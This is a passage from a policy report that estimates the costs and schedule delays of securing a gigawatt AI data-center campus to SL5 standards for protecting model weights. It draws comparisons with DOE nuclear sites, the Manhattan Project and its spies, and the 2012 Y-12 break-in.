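50 posts × 5 officers × $200,000 = $50 million a year

This is 0.6% of what the campus costs to own and run. The response teams are the most debatable item. Three officers can handle a trespasser or a suspicious technician but would have trouble holding off a trained assault team until help arrived.

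Real nuclear sites have more guards. According to Feral Jundi, a blog that summarized a GAO study, the six DOE sites that expected to keep weapons-grade material for the long term had 2,339 unionized officers and 376 supervisors, or about 450 people per site. At $200,000 per person, an average site would cost $90 million a year today. The Savannah River Site in South Carolina had 823 people, which would cost about $165 million a year, and planned to cut the number to 756.

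The size of the fenced area doesn't reliably predict how many guards a site needs. Savannah River keeps its nuclear material in a 16-acre zone, compared with 389 acres at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. But Savannah River's guards also protect a 310-square-mile site. An AI company with 500 acres could therefore need fewer guards than Savannah River or more than Pantex, depending on how many buildings and entrances it wants to guard and how many response teams it wants to staff.

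DOE's guards also train for a different kind of fight, in which they "move, shoot, and communicate" as a unit. Some have belt-fed machine guns and grenade launchers, which a private company generally couldn't buy. A commercial nuclear plant is a closer legal comparison. Federal rules require it to have at least ten armed responders available at all times, which takes 50 officers and costs about $10 million a year. That is the legal minimum for one part of the plant's force, so it is a lower bound for a campus.

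A large guard force can also be a weakness because guards can strike, as Pantex's did for 44 days in 2007. A campus with a unionized force would need trained replacements or a contract that rules out strikes.

Guards alone would not make security unaffordable. GAO reported that DOE's sites together spent $862 million on guard forces and physical security systems in fiscal 2008, which is about $1.3 billion in today's money. If one AI campus spent as much as all of those sites, its annual cost would rise by about 16%.

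### Secure buildings

Construction is harder to price because the government's best-known secure buildings also have to be safe places to handle nuclear material.

The government originally promised to finish the Uranium Processing Facility, now under construction at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, by 2025 for no more than $6.5 billion. In December 2024 it raised the total to $10.35 billion and moved completion to January 2032, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Workers there will cast enriched uranium, make special oxides and chemically recover uranium from scrap, using equipment that mostly has no counterpart in a data hall.

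The Department of Energy blames the overrun on supply chains, inflation, labor shortages, late equipment, weak planning and overly optimistic assumptions. It also found that the number of suppliers able to meet nuclear quality standards had fallen. An AI company wouldn't need those suppliers, but it would compete for the same electricians and could easily make the same planning mistakes, especially on a type of building it had never built.

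Y-12's Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility is a slightly better comparison, because it is mainly a vault. The building, which opened in 2010, cost $549 million for about 110,000 square feet, or about $5,000 per square foot. At that price, the reference campus's 3 million square feet would cost $15 billion. But much of the money went into thick concrete and nuclear safety, while a data hall needs metal shielding, filters and alarms. A high price doesn't guarantee security either. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through Y-12's fences and reached the outside of the building.

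We can't tell from either building what the shielded shell in the draft SL5 standard would cost, so we have to assume the extra cost per square foot. For comparison, the buildings on an ordinary AI campus cost $10 billion, or $3,300 per square foot, much of it for power and cooling. Bekisz's 5% would add $170 per square foot. We assume that shielding, soundproofing, power filters, vestibules and alarms would add $250 in a low case, $750 in a middle case and $2,000 in a high case, which would make the building 60% more expensive.

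### Three designs

These figures make it possible to compare three ways of protecting the reference campus:

- **Whole-campus hardening** puts all 7,000 racks in shielded halls and applies the strictest rules to power and cooling as well.
- **A graded layout** has an ordinary perimeter, hardened utilities and a fully protected core. The core here is the larger serving cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with 1,389 racks in 600,000 square feet.
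- **A small enclave** protects only the cluster of 10,000 accelerators, with 139 racks in 60,000 square feet, and leaves the utilities as they are.

The inputs cover the company's costs beyond those of an ordinary campus. For whole-campus hardening, the number of guard posts comes from the 50-post layout, the average nuclear site and Savannah River.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
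| Armed posts, whole campus | 50 | 90 | 165 |
| Armed posts, graded layout | 25 | 45 | 80 |
| Armed posts, small enclave | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Extra building cost per square foot | $250 | $750 | $2,000 |
| Extra cost per shielded rack | $20,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Hardened utilities and spares | $100 million | $300 million | $1 billion |
| Supervising builders, whole campus (person-years) | 140 | 860 | 2,400 |
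| Extra technicians and inspectors, whole campus | 50 | 260 | 580 |
| Protected machines idle because of security | 0% | 0.3% | 5% |

The supervisors would watch construction workers in future Red Zones. The number of supervisors is based on the 14,300 worker-years of construction on the site, using the same shares and ratios as the earlier staffing estimate. Each supervisor costs $200,000 a year.

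The extra technicians are needed for the two-person rule. In the low case, inspectors rely mostly on seals. They spend half an hour per rack each week in the middle case and an hour in the high case. ChinaTalk puts the average pay of a US data center operator above $120,000. Adding 50% for benefits, training and vetting brings the annual cost of each technician or inspector to $180,000.

Idle machines cost money because the company has paid for computing it can't use. The middle figure is the average loss with one repair day a week if each fault disables a single tray, and the high figure is the average loss if each fault disables a whole rack. In the smaller designs, the costs of supervision, staff and idle machines fall in proportion to the number of racks or the floor area protected.

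| Design | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-campus hardening | $210 million (2%) | $600 million (7%) | $1.9 billion (23%) |
| Graded layout | $70 million (1%) | $180 million (2%) | $530 million (6%) |
| Small enclave | $9 million (0.1%) | $20 million (0.2%) | $50 million (0.6%) |

The amounts are per year, and the percentages are shares of Epoch AI's $8.5 billion. In the middle case, hardening the whole campus would cost about $3.1 billion upfront. American Security Project proposes less than that for the entire country, so its proposal can't be meant to pay for SL5 at many large sites.

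Securing the enclave would add $20 million a year to the roughly $170 million it costs to own and run its 139 racks. That is an increase of about 12%, compared with 7% for hardening the whole campus. The enclave's percentage looks very small only when its security cost is compared with the cost of the whole campus. Even a small site needs its own guards and control room, as well as a security office to run vetting, search for bugs and manage contractors. If that office employed 50 people at $200,000 each, it would add $10 million a year to any of the three designs. This would barely change the total for the whole campus, but it would raise the enclave's security cost by half.

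The graded layout is cheap only if the core stays fairly small. If the core had to hold a training run on 5,600 racks, the middle estimate of the total cost would rise from $180 million to about $500 million a year, only a sixth less than the cost of hardening everything.

### What drives the total

People don't usually associate the most expensive items with high security. This table shows each item's yearly cost under whole-campus hardening, in millions of dollars.

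| Item | Middle | High | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded buildings | 293 | 780 | 487 |
| Idle machines | 26 | 425 | 399 |
| Shielded racks | 84 | 252 | 168 |
| Hardened utilities and spares | 39 | 130 | 91 |
| Armed guards | 90 | 165 | 75 |
| Technicians and inspectors | 47 | 104 | 57 |
| Supervising builders | 22 | 62 | 40 |

Shielding the buildings and racks accounts for more than 60% of the middle total, and its price is the least reliable input. If the task force decided that racks inside a shielded building need no shielding of their own, the company would save $84 million a year, nearly as much as the guard force costs. The emission class is still an open question, and a less demanding class could save even more because it would allow much lighter shielding of the buildings.

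Every 1% of capacity that sits idle costs $85 million a year, about the same as 425 armed officers. A security rule that slows repairs can cost more than one that requires more guards. It makes sense to spend generously on spare trays, vetted technicians and software that keeps damaged racks running, because they reduce idle time.

Inspection could become the largest item if the company opened every tray every week. This would take about 3,700 employees, cost $670 million a year, and idle another $425 million worth of machines. The total of $1.1 billion is nearly twice the middle estimate for all items combined.

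The cost of guards affects the total much less. If each officer cost $400,000 instead of $200,000, the middle total would rise by $90 million, or about 1% of the campus's annual cost. A company that objects to armed guards probably has better reasons than cost, such as liability, recruitment or the effect on staff.

Overruns are a more serious risk. If security construction ran 59% over budget, as the Uranium Processing Facility has, the middle total would rise from $600 million to about $860 million.

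The estimate also assumes that the company plans for all this before it starts building. Several security experts told Harris and Harris that SL5 would almost certainly require new facilities. If a company tried to convert running halls and had to close each of the six buildings for three months, the idle machines would cost it about $2.1 billion, nearly as much as the shielded buildings cost in the middle case.

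None of the totals include the cost of opening a new campus late, which could be the largest cost. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins et al.) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its lifetime.

### Why it might cost less

Government benchmarks include costs that an AI company could avoid. DOE pays for guards who can fight a battle because material stolen from its sites could end up in a nuclear weapon and might kill many thousands of people. At an AI campus, thieves who broke into a hall would still need time to get at the weights, and operators could cut the power to wipe the accelerators' memory. A smaller force might be enough if it could delay the intruders for the few minutes the shutdown takes.

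GAO reports that DOE has also tried to control the cost of guards by using more security technology and advanced weapons, and by moving nuclear material into fewer, better-protected places. The AI equivalent of consolidating the material is keeping the weights in as few halls as possible.

A private builder may also manage construction better. The Department of Energy admits that some of the Uranium Processing Facility's fixed-price contracts had no incentives for finishing on time and no penalties for finishing late. An AI company can write better contracts. It can also repeat one design across six buildings instead of building a one-off, so the sixth shielded hall should cost less than the first.

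The lower figures have some support for small sites. If RAND is right that its secure sites for running models need only proven technology, a 139-rack enclave may not require an expensive research program first. But a company that wants a more flexible service than RAND's design allows can't assume the same price.

### Why it might cost more

There may not yet be an emission-shielded hall with this much power. The government runs dense, liquid-cooled racks for classified work in Livermore's El Capitan, but on a far smaller scale, and there is no public information on whether its hall has radio shielding. The Foundation for American Innovation found that ordinary data center standards rarely require sufficient emission controls, so few commercial builders probably have much experience with them.

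The openings in the shield are the difficult part. Each of the six buildings would need about 167 megawatts for its computing equipment. At 480 volts, a common voltage inside US data centers, that is about 200,000 amperes, and all of it would have to pass through filters that stop signals from leaking out along the cables. Bringing the power in at 34,500 volts would reduce the current to about 2,800 amperes, so far fewer cables would have to pass through the shield. But the transformers would then be inside the Red Zone, and everyone who maintains them would have to enter it.

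Air ducts have a similar problem. The usual solution is to cover the opening with a metal honeycomb whose cells are too narrow for radio waves to pass through. To block signals at 10 gigahertz, the top of the range in the SL5 draft's rack requirement, the cells must be well under 1.8 centimeters wide, and fans have to push harder to move the same air. Liquid cooling helps because it carries most of the heat in pipes, but each pipe is another opening to treat. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether $2,000 per square foot is too low or whether careful design would make most of these problems cheap to solve.

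Shielding may also need replacing sooner than the building. Rack designs change every year or two, and each new generation may need different pipes and power cables. If the shielding lasted eight years instead of 15, its annual cost in the middle case would rise from $293 million to about $420 million.

Trusted equipment could be another large expense. According to Harris and Harris, SL5 would in practice require components made in the United States or ones that the military and intelligence agencies would trust for their most secret work. They report that many parts in current clusters come directly from China. American Security Project's examples include circuit boards, optical transceivers and liquid-cooling equipment. If secure sourcing raised the price of the racks by only 5%, it would add $260 million a year, almost three times the cost of the guards in the middle case. One former intelligence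 official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense is to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing every component. No company could do that for one campus for close to these totals.

The estimate covers only physical protection at one site and the staff needed to run it. SL5 also calls for secure software, redesigned accelerators, protected offices for researchers and counterintelligence support for senior staff, so a company that paid only for the items in the table would not reach SL5. Some of these additional costs would be spread over all of the company's campuses.

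The feasibility study that Nevo proposes would include detailed construction requirements, which could replace many of the guesses here. Harris and Harris would start much smaller, perhaps with a secured group of eight GPUs that testers can attack before anyone builds a larger version. A company could go further and build a single shielded room for 139 racks. Even at the high prices above, shielding the room and its racks would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of what the campus costs each year. The company would then know the actual price of shielding before deciding whether to shield the other 98% of the site.

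## Do the Manhattan Project sites show that it can be done?

The Manhattan Project, the US program that made the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the nearest precedent for building a huge industrial site quickly and guarding it closely. Workers enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium at Hanford, Washington, while scientists designed the bombs at a laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. General Leslie Groves ran the program through the Army's Manhattan District.

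### Size and speed

The Army took large tracts of remote land. About 3,000 people left the 59,000 acres at Oak Ridge within weeks, according to the Department of Energy (2010). The Hanford site covered 400,000 acres, and most of its 1,500 residents were gone by mid-July 1943, according to the Department of Energy's *Hanford Engineer Works*.

Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) counts 125,310 employees at the peak in mid-1944 and about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Hanford Construction Camp*, recruiters interviewed more than 225,000 candidates to fill 45,000 to 53,000 jobs at Hanford alone.

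The costs in the table come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on the Atomic Energy Commission's official history. The conversion to today's dollars is approximate because estimates of inflation since 1944 vary by price index.

| | Oak Ridge | Hanford | Reference campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 59,000 acres | 400,000 acres | 500 acres |
| Construction workers leaving each month | 17% | 20% | 8% (assumed) |
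| Operating staff | 22,000 at one plant, 12,000 at another | Not given | 500 |
| Cost at the time | $1.19 billion | $390 million | |
| Cost in today's dollars | $22 billion to $29 billion | $7 billion to $9 billion | About $32 billion for racks and buildings |
| Groundbreaking to first operation | 11 months (Y-12) | 13 months (B Reactor) | 16 months at Abilene |

A gigawatt campus therefore costs at least as much as Oak Ridge did and is built almost as fast, but with far fewer people, which should make vetting easier.

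The turnover is less encouraging. If a fifth of the construction workers leave every month, the average worker stays five months. At that rate, about 34,000 different people would work at the reference campus, more than the 28,600 in the high case for vetting. The Manhattan Project's totals also show high turnover, with almost five hires for every job at peak employment.

Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium with giant magnets, was delayed mainly because Groves had skipped the pilot plant, not because guards slowed construction. Builders broke ground in February 1943, and the first unit began trial runs that autumn. Tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnets shorted out, so Groves shut the unit down in December. A second unit started in January 1944, but the first four did not run together until April, four months late. According to the Department of Energy, security did make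 a shortage of skilled labor worse, because only workers with special clearances could do some of the jobs.

At Hanford, builders broke ground for the B Reactor's cooling plant in August 1943 and began on the reactor in February 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum. The reactor started up in September 1944. These dates are good evidence that a site can be built quickly under tight security, at least when a government gives the project's managers everything they ask for.

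### How the security worked

Each site had a tall barbed-wire fence and checkpoints that military police guarded around the clock, as the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes. There were more barriers inside the fence. The Oak Ridge plants were in separate valleys, away from the town, and staff at Los Alamos passed through another set of gates to reach the laboratories. Everyone, including children, wore a badge.

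Children lived there because the Army had built towns for the workers. There was hardly any housing nearby, and security officers wanted to keep the workforce apart from the general population. According to the Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge Town Site*, a town planned for 5,000 residents grew into a community of 61,000 in and around the town, at a cost of more than $100 million. A campus with 500 permanent staff wouldn't need a town, but a company that wanted its researchers on the site would face a small version of the same problem.

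Groves considered compartmentalization the heart of security. Each person got only the information his job required. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* reports that the Army split up plant blueprints so that no one could see the whole design, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at Y-12 got a plausible but false account of what they were making.

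The rules also covered exchanges between sites. In June 1943 Groves and the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories agreed on which topics their scientists could discuss, who could discuss them, and in what form. For the most sensitive matters, Los Alamos had to send either its director, Robert Oppenheimer, or a named group leader to Chicago.

Many scientists hated compartmentalization. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had hidden a way to make enough uranium for a bomb 18 months earlier. His claim can't be tested, and he was one of the policy's fiercest critics. James Franck, another physicist, conceded that the officers had to be unrelenting, but he thought the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

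Background checks were quick and shallow by modern standards. Wellerstein notes that by 1942 the FBI was receiving 110,000 requests a month from the military in general to check names against its files. That monthly figure is close to the total of 121,000 background investigations now open at the US agency that does most of them. The Manhattan Project turned down a huge number of applicants for Oak Ridge and Hanford, but it also hired people it had doubts about when it needed their skills.

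Oppenheimer was the most important of these. In June 1943 an Army investigator, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Pash suggested replacing him, training a possible successor, or warning him and giving him bodyguards who would also watch him. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in July anyway, because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves was probably right, since the bomb worked and Oppenheimer was not one of the known spies. But Groves was responsible for both the schedule and the security, and a company that certifies its own site will have an executive in the same position.

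The Army also watched its workers and the press. Counterintelligence agents posed as electricians, painters and gamblers, and one worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. Security officers recruited ordinary workers at Oak Ridge to report on their colleagues. At Los Alamos, censors read the mail. Other staff checked 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for mentions of the project, and in June 1943 the government asked editors not to print anything about atomic energy.

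### The spies had passes

The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that, by the project's own count, agents handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information, about 100 of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In one case, agents traced alarming sermons about uranium 235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

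U.S. agents broke up Soviet spying at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories, but at least four Soviet spies were inside the main sites, and investigators identified none of them until after the war. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) points out that the official history, written in 1944, was wrong to conclude that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out.

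| Spy | Job | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British team at Los Alamos | Theory and design of the plutonium bomb | Confessed in 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos, 18 when he arrived | Experiments for the plutonium bomb | Never charged, publicly identified in the 1990s |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Parts for the bomb's explosive lenses | Arrested in 1950 |
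| George Koval | Army radiation safety technician at Oak Ridge | Several production areas | Left the country in 1948, honored by Russia in 2007 |

None of the four had to break in, but the weakness was different in each case. Fuchs had been a communist in Germany before he fled to Britain, and he was already spying when he came to the United States. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was not a security risk. A campus owner who accepts a supplier's vetting of its own engineers takes the same risk.

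Hall volunteered information to the Soviets while on leave in New York in 1944, after he had been working at Los Alamos for months. A background check when he was hired would have found little about an 18-year-old who had not yet decided to spy. Rescreening staff, as the draft SL5 standard requires, gives a company more chances to notice such a change, but only if the person leaves some sign of it.

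Greenglass shows that a spy doesn't have to be a senior scientist. His sketches of the lens molds were crude, and compartmentalization probably limited what he could explain. But the sketches still helped the Soviets check what better-informed spies were telling them.

Koval is the most worrying case for an AI campus. He was born in Iowa but moved to the Soviet Union with his family in the 1930s, and Soviet military intelligence trained him before he returned. A thorough background check might have found his years there. The US Army drafted him and gave him a job measuring radiation, which took him into parts of Oak Ridge that most workers never saw. Compartmentalization can't work for people whose jobs take them everywhere, which on a campus means the fire inspectors, the cooling engineers and, above all, the people who escort everyone else.

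The spies passed on knowledge, in notes, drawings and conversation. As far as is known, none of them stole enough uranium or plutonium to help make a bomb. Their success is strong evidence that guards and fences won't protect training methods, which people can also carry out in their heads. It is weaker evidence about weights, because nobody can memorize two terabytes. To steal weights, Koval would have needed a drive and a machine to copy from, and the rules against portable devices, working alone and large data transfers are meant to prevent that.

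### Faults that looked like sabotage

Protection against sabotage seems to have gone better. The National Counterintelligence Center reports no confirmed case of enemy sabotage during the war, although the Army investigated every breakdown, fire and accident that had no obvious cause.

Y-12's failed magnets were one such case. Engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt in the cooling oil, which they blamed on a careless manufacturer. At the gaseous diffusion plant, another uranium plant at Oak Ridge, inspectors found that someone had driven nails through the covering of vital electric cables from the power station. Nobody caught the culprit, but the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

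A company couldn't investigate this thoroughly on a campus with about 250 failures a day. If only 1% had no obvious cause, investigators would have about 900 cases a year, compared with about 200 suspected sabotage cases during the entire Manhattan Project. They would have to use software to find patterns, and could take apart only the most suspicious parts.

Hanford was also vulnerable because it depended on unguarded power lines outside its 400,000-acre site. On March 10, 1945, a Japanese balloon carrying bombs drifted into a line between two dams far from the site. The bombs didn't explode, but the surge in the line triggered safety devices that briefly shut down all three reactors. The balloon probably wasn't aimed at Hanford.

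### What a company can't copy

The Army could do things no AI company can. It took the land at Hanford under war powers, as the National Park Service's *About Hanford* notes. It borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury when copper for the magnets ran short. It drafted some of the suspected spies at Berkeley and posted them where it could watch them.

The project's power over workers was just as unusual. According to the Manhattan District's personnel history, the federal employment service sent applicants to top-priority projects before offering them any other job. Someone who quit while the project still needed him could, in principle, be kept out of other work for 60 days. Officials also delayed union elections because public hearings might reveal secrets. Construction turnover was still 17% to 20% a month, so a company without such powers would have to pay its vetted crews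 to stay rather than rely on loyalty alone.

The wartime sites also had only one customer. Hanford's plutonium went to Los Alamos in a few guarded shipments, the first in February 1945. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for one dollar above its costs, gave the government its patents and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. An AI developer wants to sell its model's answers to millions of people, many of them abroad, and its servers send data out every second. It may also share the site with a competitor. A campus reserved for government work would resemble Hanford much more than a commercial campus would.

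The products differ even more. By the end of February 1944, Y-12's second unit had made about 200 grams of partly enriched uranium, far too little for a bomb. Such material is hard to steal in useful amounts, and a careful inventory will show that some is missing. An inventory won't reveal that a file has been copied, because the original is still there.

A stolen bomb design also left the thief with most of the work. Wellerstein mentions estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, roughly as many as the Americans hired. The Soviets tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, four years after the spies delivered the plans. A state that stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as it loaded them onto enough chips. An AI developer may therefore lose its lead in a single theft, whereas the Manhattan Project could keep its lead for years despite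 some leaks.

The Manhattan Project also tried to keep the sites themselves secret. Most of the workers didn't know what they were making until they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, and congressional leaders hid the project's funding from nearly all of their colleagues. The secrecy was never complete, though. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and censors had to stop the story from spreading. Today anyone can look up the size and estimated power of the Abilene campus. A company can hide which hall holds the weights, but it has to assume that the attacker knows everything visible from above.

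The difference in foreign staff is smaller than it first appears. Enrico Fermi led the team that built the first reactor while he was still an Italian citizen and the United States was at war with Italy. The Army weighed the risk each foreigner posed against what he could contribute, and on that basis it admitted both Fermi and Fuchs. Excluding all foreigners would have kept out Fuchs but not Hall, Greenglass or Koval, who were all American citizens.

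### The comparison in the AI debate

The best-known recent use of the comparison is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of the most advanced AI work within a few years, much as it had with the atomic bomb. He wanted data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases, and he doubted that private companies could resist a determined state without government help.

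In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people in all areas. A year later President Trump made the same comparison in his order for the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program on AI for science. Both used it mainly to argue for speed and ambition. The Manhattan Project's history supports the argument about speed, but it doesn't show that a crash program keeps its secrets.

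*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) objects that rivals would notice such a project and might sabotage it before it succeeded. In 1943 neither Germany nor Japan could have mounted a serious attack on Oak Ridge, even if they had known its purpose. The risk of sabotage is a strong objection to a public race for dominance but a much weaker one to guarding models that already exist, because making a site harder to steal from gives rivals less reason to attack it than a bid for dominance would.

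Nevo's proposal for government-owned SL5 sites would copy a more useful part of the Manhattan Project precedent, the national laboratories that grew out of it. Government ownership would restore the single customer and some of the legal powers that a private campus lacks, but it would not guarantee that the guards stay alert.

### Y-12 in 2012

Y-12 is still a nuclear weapons plant, and a break-in there in July 2012 shows that protection can fail decades after a site is built. Three peace activists cut through the fences with ordinary bolt cutters and reached the uranium storage building without being stopped. They painted slogans, splashed human blood and hammered on the wall, but never got inside.

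The Department of Energy's inspector general found that the equipment had detected the intruders, but people had failed to act on it. Guards were used to frequent false alarms. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months. Officers inside the building mistook the hammering for maintenance work. One contractor ran the plant while another supplied the guards, which made it harder to get broken equipment fixed.

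An AI campus would have all of these problems from its first day. Builders would be working next to finished halls and technicians would make about 100 repair visits a day, so guards would get used to ignoring noises and alarms. The developer, the landlord, the chip owner and the guard company could each assume that someone else was responsible for fixing a broken camera. The operator should give one manager the authority to get it repaired as urgently as a failed server rack, and should send in testers without warning to check whether guards respond.

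## How much delay would it cause, and would competitors accept it?

The Army built Oak Ridge and Hanford quickly under tight security, but an AI company has no wartime powers and has to fit its security work into a schedule that competitors are trying to beat.

### Construction times

An AI campus opens in stages, so its first hall can be running long before the site reaches a gigawatt. Stargate Abilene and Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana both had working halls about 16 months after crews began clearing the land.

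| Site | Work began | First use | Time to first use | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 months | 1,037 megawatts after 32 months |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months | 824 megawatts after 29 months |
| NSA data center, Utah | 2011 | 2014 | More than 3 years | |
| Geospatial-intelligence headquarters, Virginia | 2007 | 2011 | About 4 years | |
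| Geospatial-intelligence campus, St. Louis | 2019 | 2025 | About 6 years | |

The New Carlisle dates are from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Like its dates for Abilene, they are estimates based largely on satellite images. For other sites, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Quartz (2026) reported that Colossus 2 was meant to reach a gigawatt in 12 months.

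Much of the variation in build time depends on where the electricity comes from. In Epoch AI's data on 20 US sites, those that generate their own power took an average of 13 months to first operation, and those that rely on the grid took 25, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis by Phillips-Robins et al. For future projects, Phillips-Robins et al. assume 18 and 30 months, partly because grid connection queues have grown and partly because Epoch AI may track unusually fast projects.

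There are few public figures for accredited secure buildings, but these three took at least twice as long as the AI campuses. Only part of the difference can be due to security, because federal budgeting and contracting slow most government projects, two of the three are mainly offices, and electrical faults delayed the one in Utah.

### Which security work would hold up the opening?

A project's critical path is the chain of tasks that sets its finish date. If one of those tasks takes an extra week, the building opens a week late. Other tasks can run at the same time and have some slack, so a short delay in one of them doesn't delay the opening.

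Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that construction of the first two buildings at Abilene began in September 2024 and that the first racks arrived nine months later. Epoch AI generally assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Much of the work for SL5 would have to fit into those five months, because nobody can test a shield until all its panels are in place or search a hall until builders have stopped changing it.

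The company can hire guards, put up fences and order power filters while builders work on the shell, so these tasks delay the opening only if they start too late. Vetting can also happen during construction, but a full government check takes about five months, so the contractor would have to name the finishing crew about six months into a 16-month project.

The steps in the next table are harder to do at the same time as other work. Neither RAND nor the SL5 Task Force says how long they take, so the table's numbers are assumptions. For the vetted crew, the table adds 10%, 40% or 100% to the usual 150 days because fewer people would do the work and the trades would take turns.

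| Extra weeks before the first hall opens | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing shielding and filters | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Testing the shield and fixing leaks | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Searching the empty hall | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Slower fitting-out by a vetted crew | 2 | 9 | 21 |
| Final approval | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **4** | **19** | **49** |

In the middle case, a 16-month project would take about 20 months. Later buildings could avoid falling further behind only if the company had enough vetted workers. Abilene's eight buildings opened over about 13 months. If the reference campus opened its six buildings over the same period, one would open every 2.6 months. Each would need about seven months of fitting-out, so crews would be working in up to three buildings at once. To do the work in 20 months instead of two and a half years, the company would need about 430 to 860 vetted people,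 50% more than in the earlier estimate.

The security work might not delay the opening if the site is already waiting for electricity. Abilene's on-site turbines took 13 months to build, according to Cleanview, and were finished after the first two buildings were already running on an existing substation. At a site that has to wait a year for a grid connection, the company could start construction 19 weeks earlier and have the buildings ready when the power arrives. Financing $10 billion of buildings for those extra 19 weeks at 6% a year would cost about $220 million.

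### The price of a late opening

Phillips-Robins et al. put the cost of a one-year delay at $543 million for a 100-megawatt US data center, or about 5.5% of its value over its life. A six-month delay costs $353 million and a three-month delay $178 million. Their model makes several assumptions:

- The data center runs for 12 years, after which it is worth eight times its average annual operating earnings.
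- It uses GB200 chips that initially rent for $10 an hour, and it replaces its chips every four years.
- Customers use 70% of the capacity.
- The owner is a big technology company whose capital costs about 6% a year after inflation.

Revenue would start at nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay might seem to cost more than $2 billion. The estimate is much lower because the model moves most of the spending back along with the revenue. The company earns the same money later, and the loss is roughly what it costs to wait:

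**cost of delay ≈ value × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + cost of capital)^years)**

If the value is $10 billion and the cost of capital is 6%, a one-year delay costs $566 million, close to the model's result. The model values computing at rental prices, so it excludes the loss to an AI developer that a competitor overtakes. Phillips-Robins et al. mention this loss as a reason delays matter but do not estimate its size.

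They say the analysis is similar for a gigawatt, because most costs grow in proportion to computing capacity. Multiplying by ten gives $5.4 billion for a one-year delay. That estimate is reasonable if every hall opens a year late, but if security delays only the core, the rest of the campus can open on time.

| Part of the campus delayed | 4 weeks | 19 weeks | 49 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,000 racks | $550 million | $2.6 billion | $5.2 billion |
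| Core of 1,389 racks | $110 million | $520 million | $1.0 billion |
| Enclave of 139 racks | $11 million | $52 million | $100 million |

A 19-week delay to the whole campus would cost almost as much as the $3.1 billion of extra construction and equipment. Both are one-time costs, unlike the yearly cost of guards and inspectors.

A surprise delay would be worse than a planned one, because the company couldn't put off buying the chips. The reference campus's racks cost about $5.2 billion a year, so each month in a warehouse wastes about $430 million of their working life. Security managers should therefore check the shield for leaks before the racks arrive.

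AI companies already pay a lot for speed. Cleanview reports that Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants. A typical building without chips costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. On Carnegie's figures, the extra $8 billion to $10 billion would be worth paying only if it saved about a year and a half. Some of the extra money replaces electricity the company would otherwise buy, so not all of it pays for speed. But the spending suggests that a developer values a month saved more than a landlord renting out chips would.

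### Early design and retrofits

Even ordinary perimeter security is sometimes not working when a data center opens, so the owner has to rely on temporary measures, according to *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025). Dunton wrote the paper for the Security Industry Association, whose members sell security equipment, and drew on operators, installers and manufacturers, but does not say how often security is late.

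The paper also helps explain why security has to be retrofitted. Physical security gets 5% or less of the construction budget, and sometimes less than 1% at the largest companies. Builders often cut it late in the project, then add what they left out as a retrofit. Some specifications are copied from older sites or other industries, such as cameras that are meant to recognize faces but are mounted too high, at 18 feet.

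A subcontractor can substitute a different part without anyone noticing, even when the specification is more than 70 pages long. At a shielded hall, a cheaper filter could let signals leak out through the power cables. An attacker could also exploit the lack of checks to get a tampered part installed.

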